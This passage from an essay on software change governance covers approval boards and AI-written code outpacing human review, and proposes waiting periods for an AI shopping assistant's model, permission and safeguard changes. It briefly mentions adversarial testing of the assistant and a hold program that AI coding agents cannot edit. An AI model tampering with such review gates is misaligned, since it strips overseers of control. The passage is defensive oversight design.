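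One sentence in DORA's report says earlier research linked heavy approval to lower failure rates. This is probably a mistake, because the next paragraph cites the same research for the opposite conclusion. *Accelerate*, a 2018 book based on the earlier surveys, found no correlation between heavy approval and failures, according to Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*.

The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Implementing Technology Change* (2021) examined over a million technology changes that a sample of financial firms made in 2019. It reports that 3.8% of major changes caused an incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes. Approval boards passed more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms they rejected none all year. The boards may have improved some proposals before approving them, but they still approved changes that led to 2,600 incidents.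 Firms that made smaller, more frequent releases had fewer problems, though firms with better technology may also find it easier to release often.

Neither DORA nor the FCA measured a fixed waiting period. A board that meets once a fortnight delays the decision and also gives it to people who may not understand the change. A small team can set a waiting period without a board and have a colleague who knows the code review the change during that time.

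### When AI writes the code

A colleague's attention is becoming scarcer as AI writes more code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling their output with AI within a year. Each developer's output rose from about 21 pull requests (proposed changes to the code) a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

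The company's pull requests roughly tripled, but the number of reviewers grew only by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about as many changes as before but approved roughly twice as many without comment. This looks like rubber-stamping, but a reviewer may have read a change carefully and had nothing to add, particularly after an AI reviewer had commented on it.

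The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is somewhat reassuring. But developers reverse a change only after somebody notices a problem, so an undiscovered security flaw would not show up in this share. He and colleagues also warn that the company was an unusually favorable case, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects.

A waiting period would not have solved this company's problem, because its reviewers were short of attention. Suppose each member of a five-person team can spend five hours a week on reviews, or 25 hours altogether. If the team reviews 20 changes a week, each change gets 75 minutes. If AI doubles the number of changes, each change gets 37.5 minutes, whether it waits an hour or two weeks. The team can protect its attention only by choosing which changes to review more closely.

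### A waiting period for a team of five

A hypothetical team of five runs an AI assistant for online shops. The assistant answers customers' questions and can issue small refunds, using a model that the team rents from a large developer. The team makes about 20 changes a week, and on average one of them is risky enough to need a waiting period.

| Change | Wait | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|---|
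| A new model, or a new version of the old one | 7 days | Runs 300 past requests through both models and reads the answers that differ |
| Wider permissions, such as larger refunds | 3 working days | Tries to trick a test copy of the assistant into misusing them |
| A removed or weakened safeguard | 7 days | Checks what the safeguard blocked last month and what would have happened without it |
| Anything else | None | Reads the change as usual |

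With 300 requests, the reviewer has a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 100 requests, but would probably miss one that occurs once in 10,000. The wait lasts a week, longer than the test requires, so that the model's other customers have time to report problems.

A simple program can hold any change to the model's name, the list of permissions or the safeguard settings for the waiting period, so the team doesn't rely on people to flag their own proposals as risky. The program compares permissions with those at the last completed wait, so that someone can't avoid a wait by raising the refund limit by a dollar a day. AI agents that write some of the team's code should not be able to edit this program.

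The proposer has to send the reviewer the full change and any test results on the first day. The four colleagues take turns as reviewer. Before the wait ends, the current reviewer must write either an objection with a technical reason or a note naming the biggest remaining doubt and the test that addressed it. Anyone else may also object. If nobody writes anything, the proposal lapses.

An objection stops the change until the objector withdraws it or the three people who are neither proposer nor objector all overrule it in writing. Apache's veto is absolute, but a five-person company can't let one member block its product forever. Apache's requirement of three yes votes would also be too strict, because with one person proposing and another on holiday, all three remaining members would have to vote yes.

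Review takes perhaps three of the team's 200 hours a week. To apply the cost test from the first section, suppose one in ten held changes is harmful and would cost $50,000, and review prevents 30% of that harm. The expected benefit is 0.10 × 0.30 × $50,000, or $1,500 per held change. If each day of delay to a good change costs $100, a week's wait has an expected cost of $630. Three hours of a reviewer's time might add $300, leaving a net benefit of $570 per held change.

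An ordinary change might have a 2% chance of causing $2,000 of damage. Holding it for a week would have an expected benefit of $12 and cost $686, not counting the cost of review. With these invented numbers, the team can easily afford to hold one change a week but not all 20.

Most security fixes would not have to wait, because fixing a vulnerability rarely requires a new model, wider permissions or a weaker safeguard. A colleague reviews the fix and it goes live within the hour. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends making the normal process fast enough to handle emergencies.

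The team still needs a separate route for changes that can't wait. Suppose a customer discovers at 3 a.m. that the assistant is revealing other people's addresses, and only one engineer is awake. She may switch off a feature, narrow a permission or restore an earlier version on her own. If the developer suddenly withdraws the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June, she may switch to another model that has already completed the full waiting period. She may not use this route to widen permissions or remove a safeguard, however urgent it seems. If a safeguard is leaking the addresses, she has to turn off the feature it protects.

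She records what she did and what harm the wait would have allowed. On the next working day, a colleague who had no part in the fix reviews it. No held change can go ahead until the colleague has finished, so the whole team has a reason to get the review done. The fix stays in place even if the review is late, because letting it expire would reopen the hole.

The team should also count how often it uses the emergency route. At some firms in the FCA's sample, emergencies made up almost 20% of all changes. If this team declares an emergency every week, it is probably holding the wrong changes or holding them too long.
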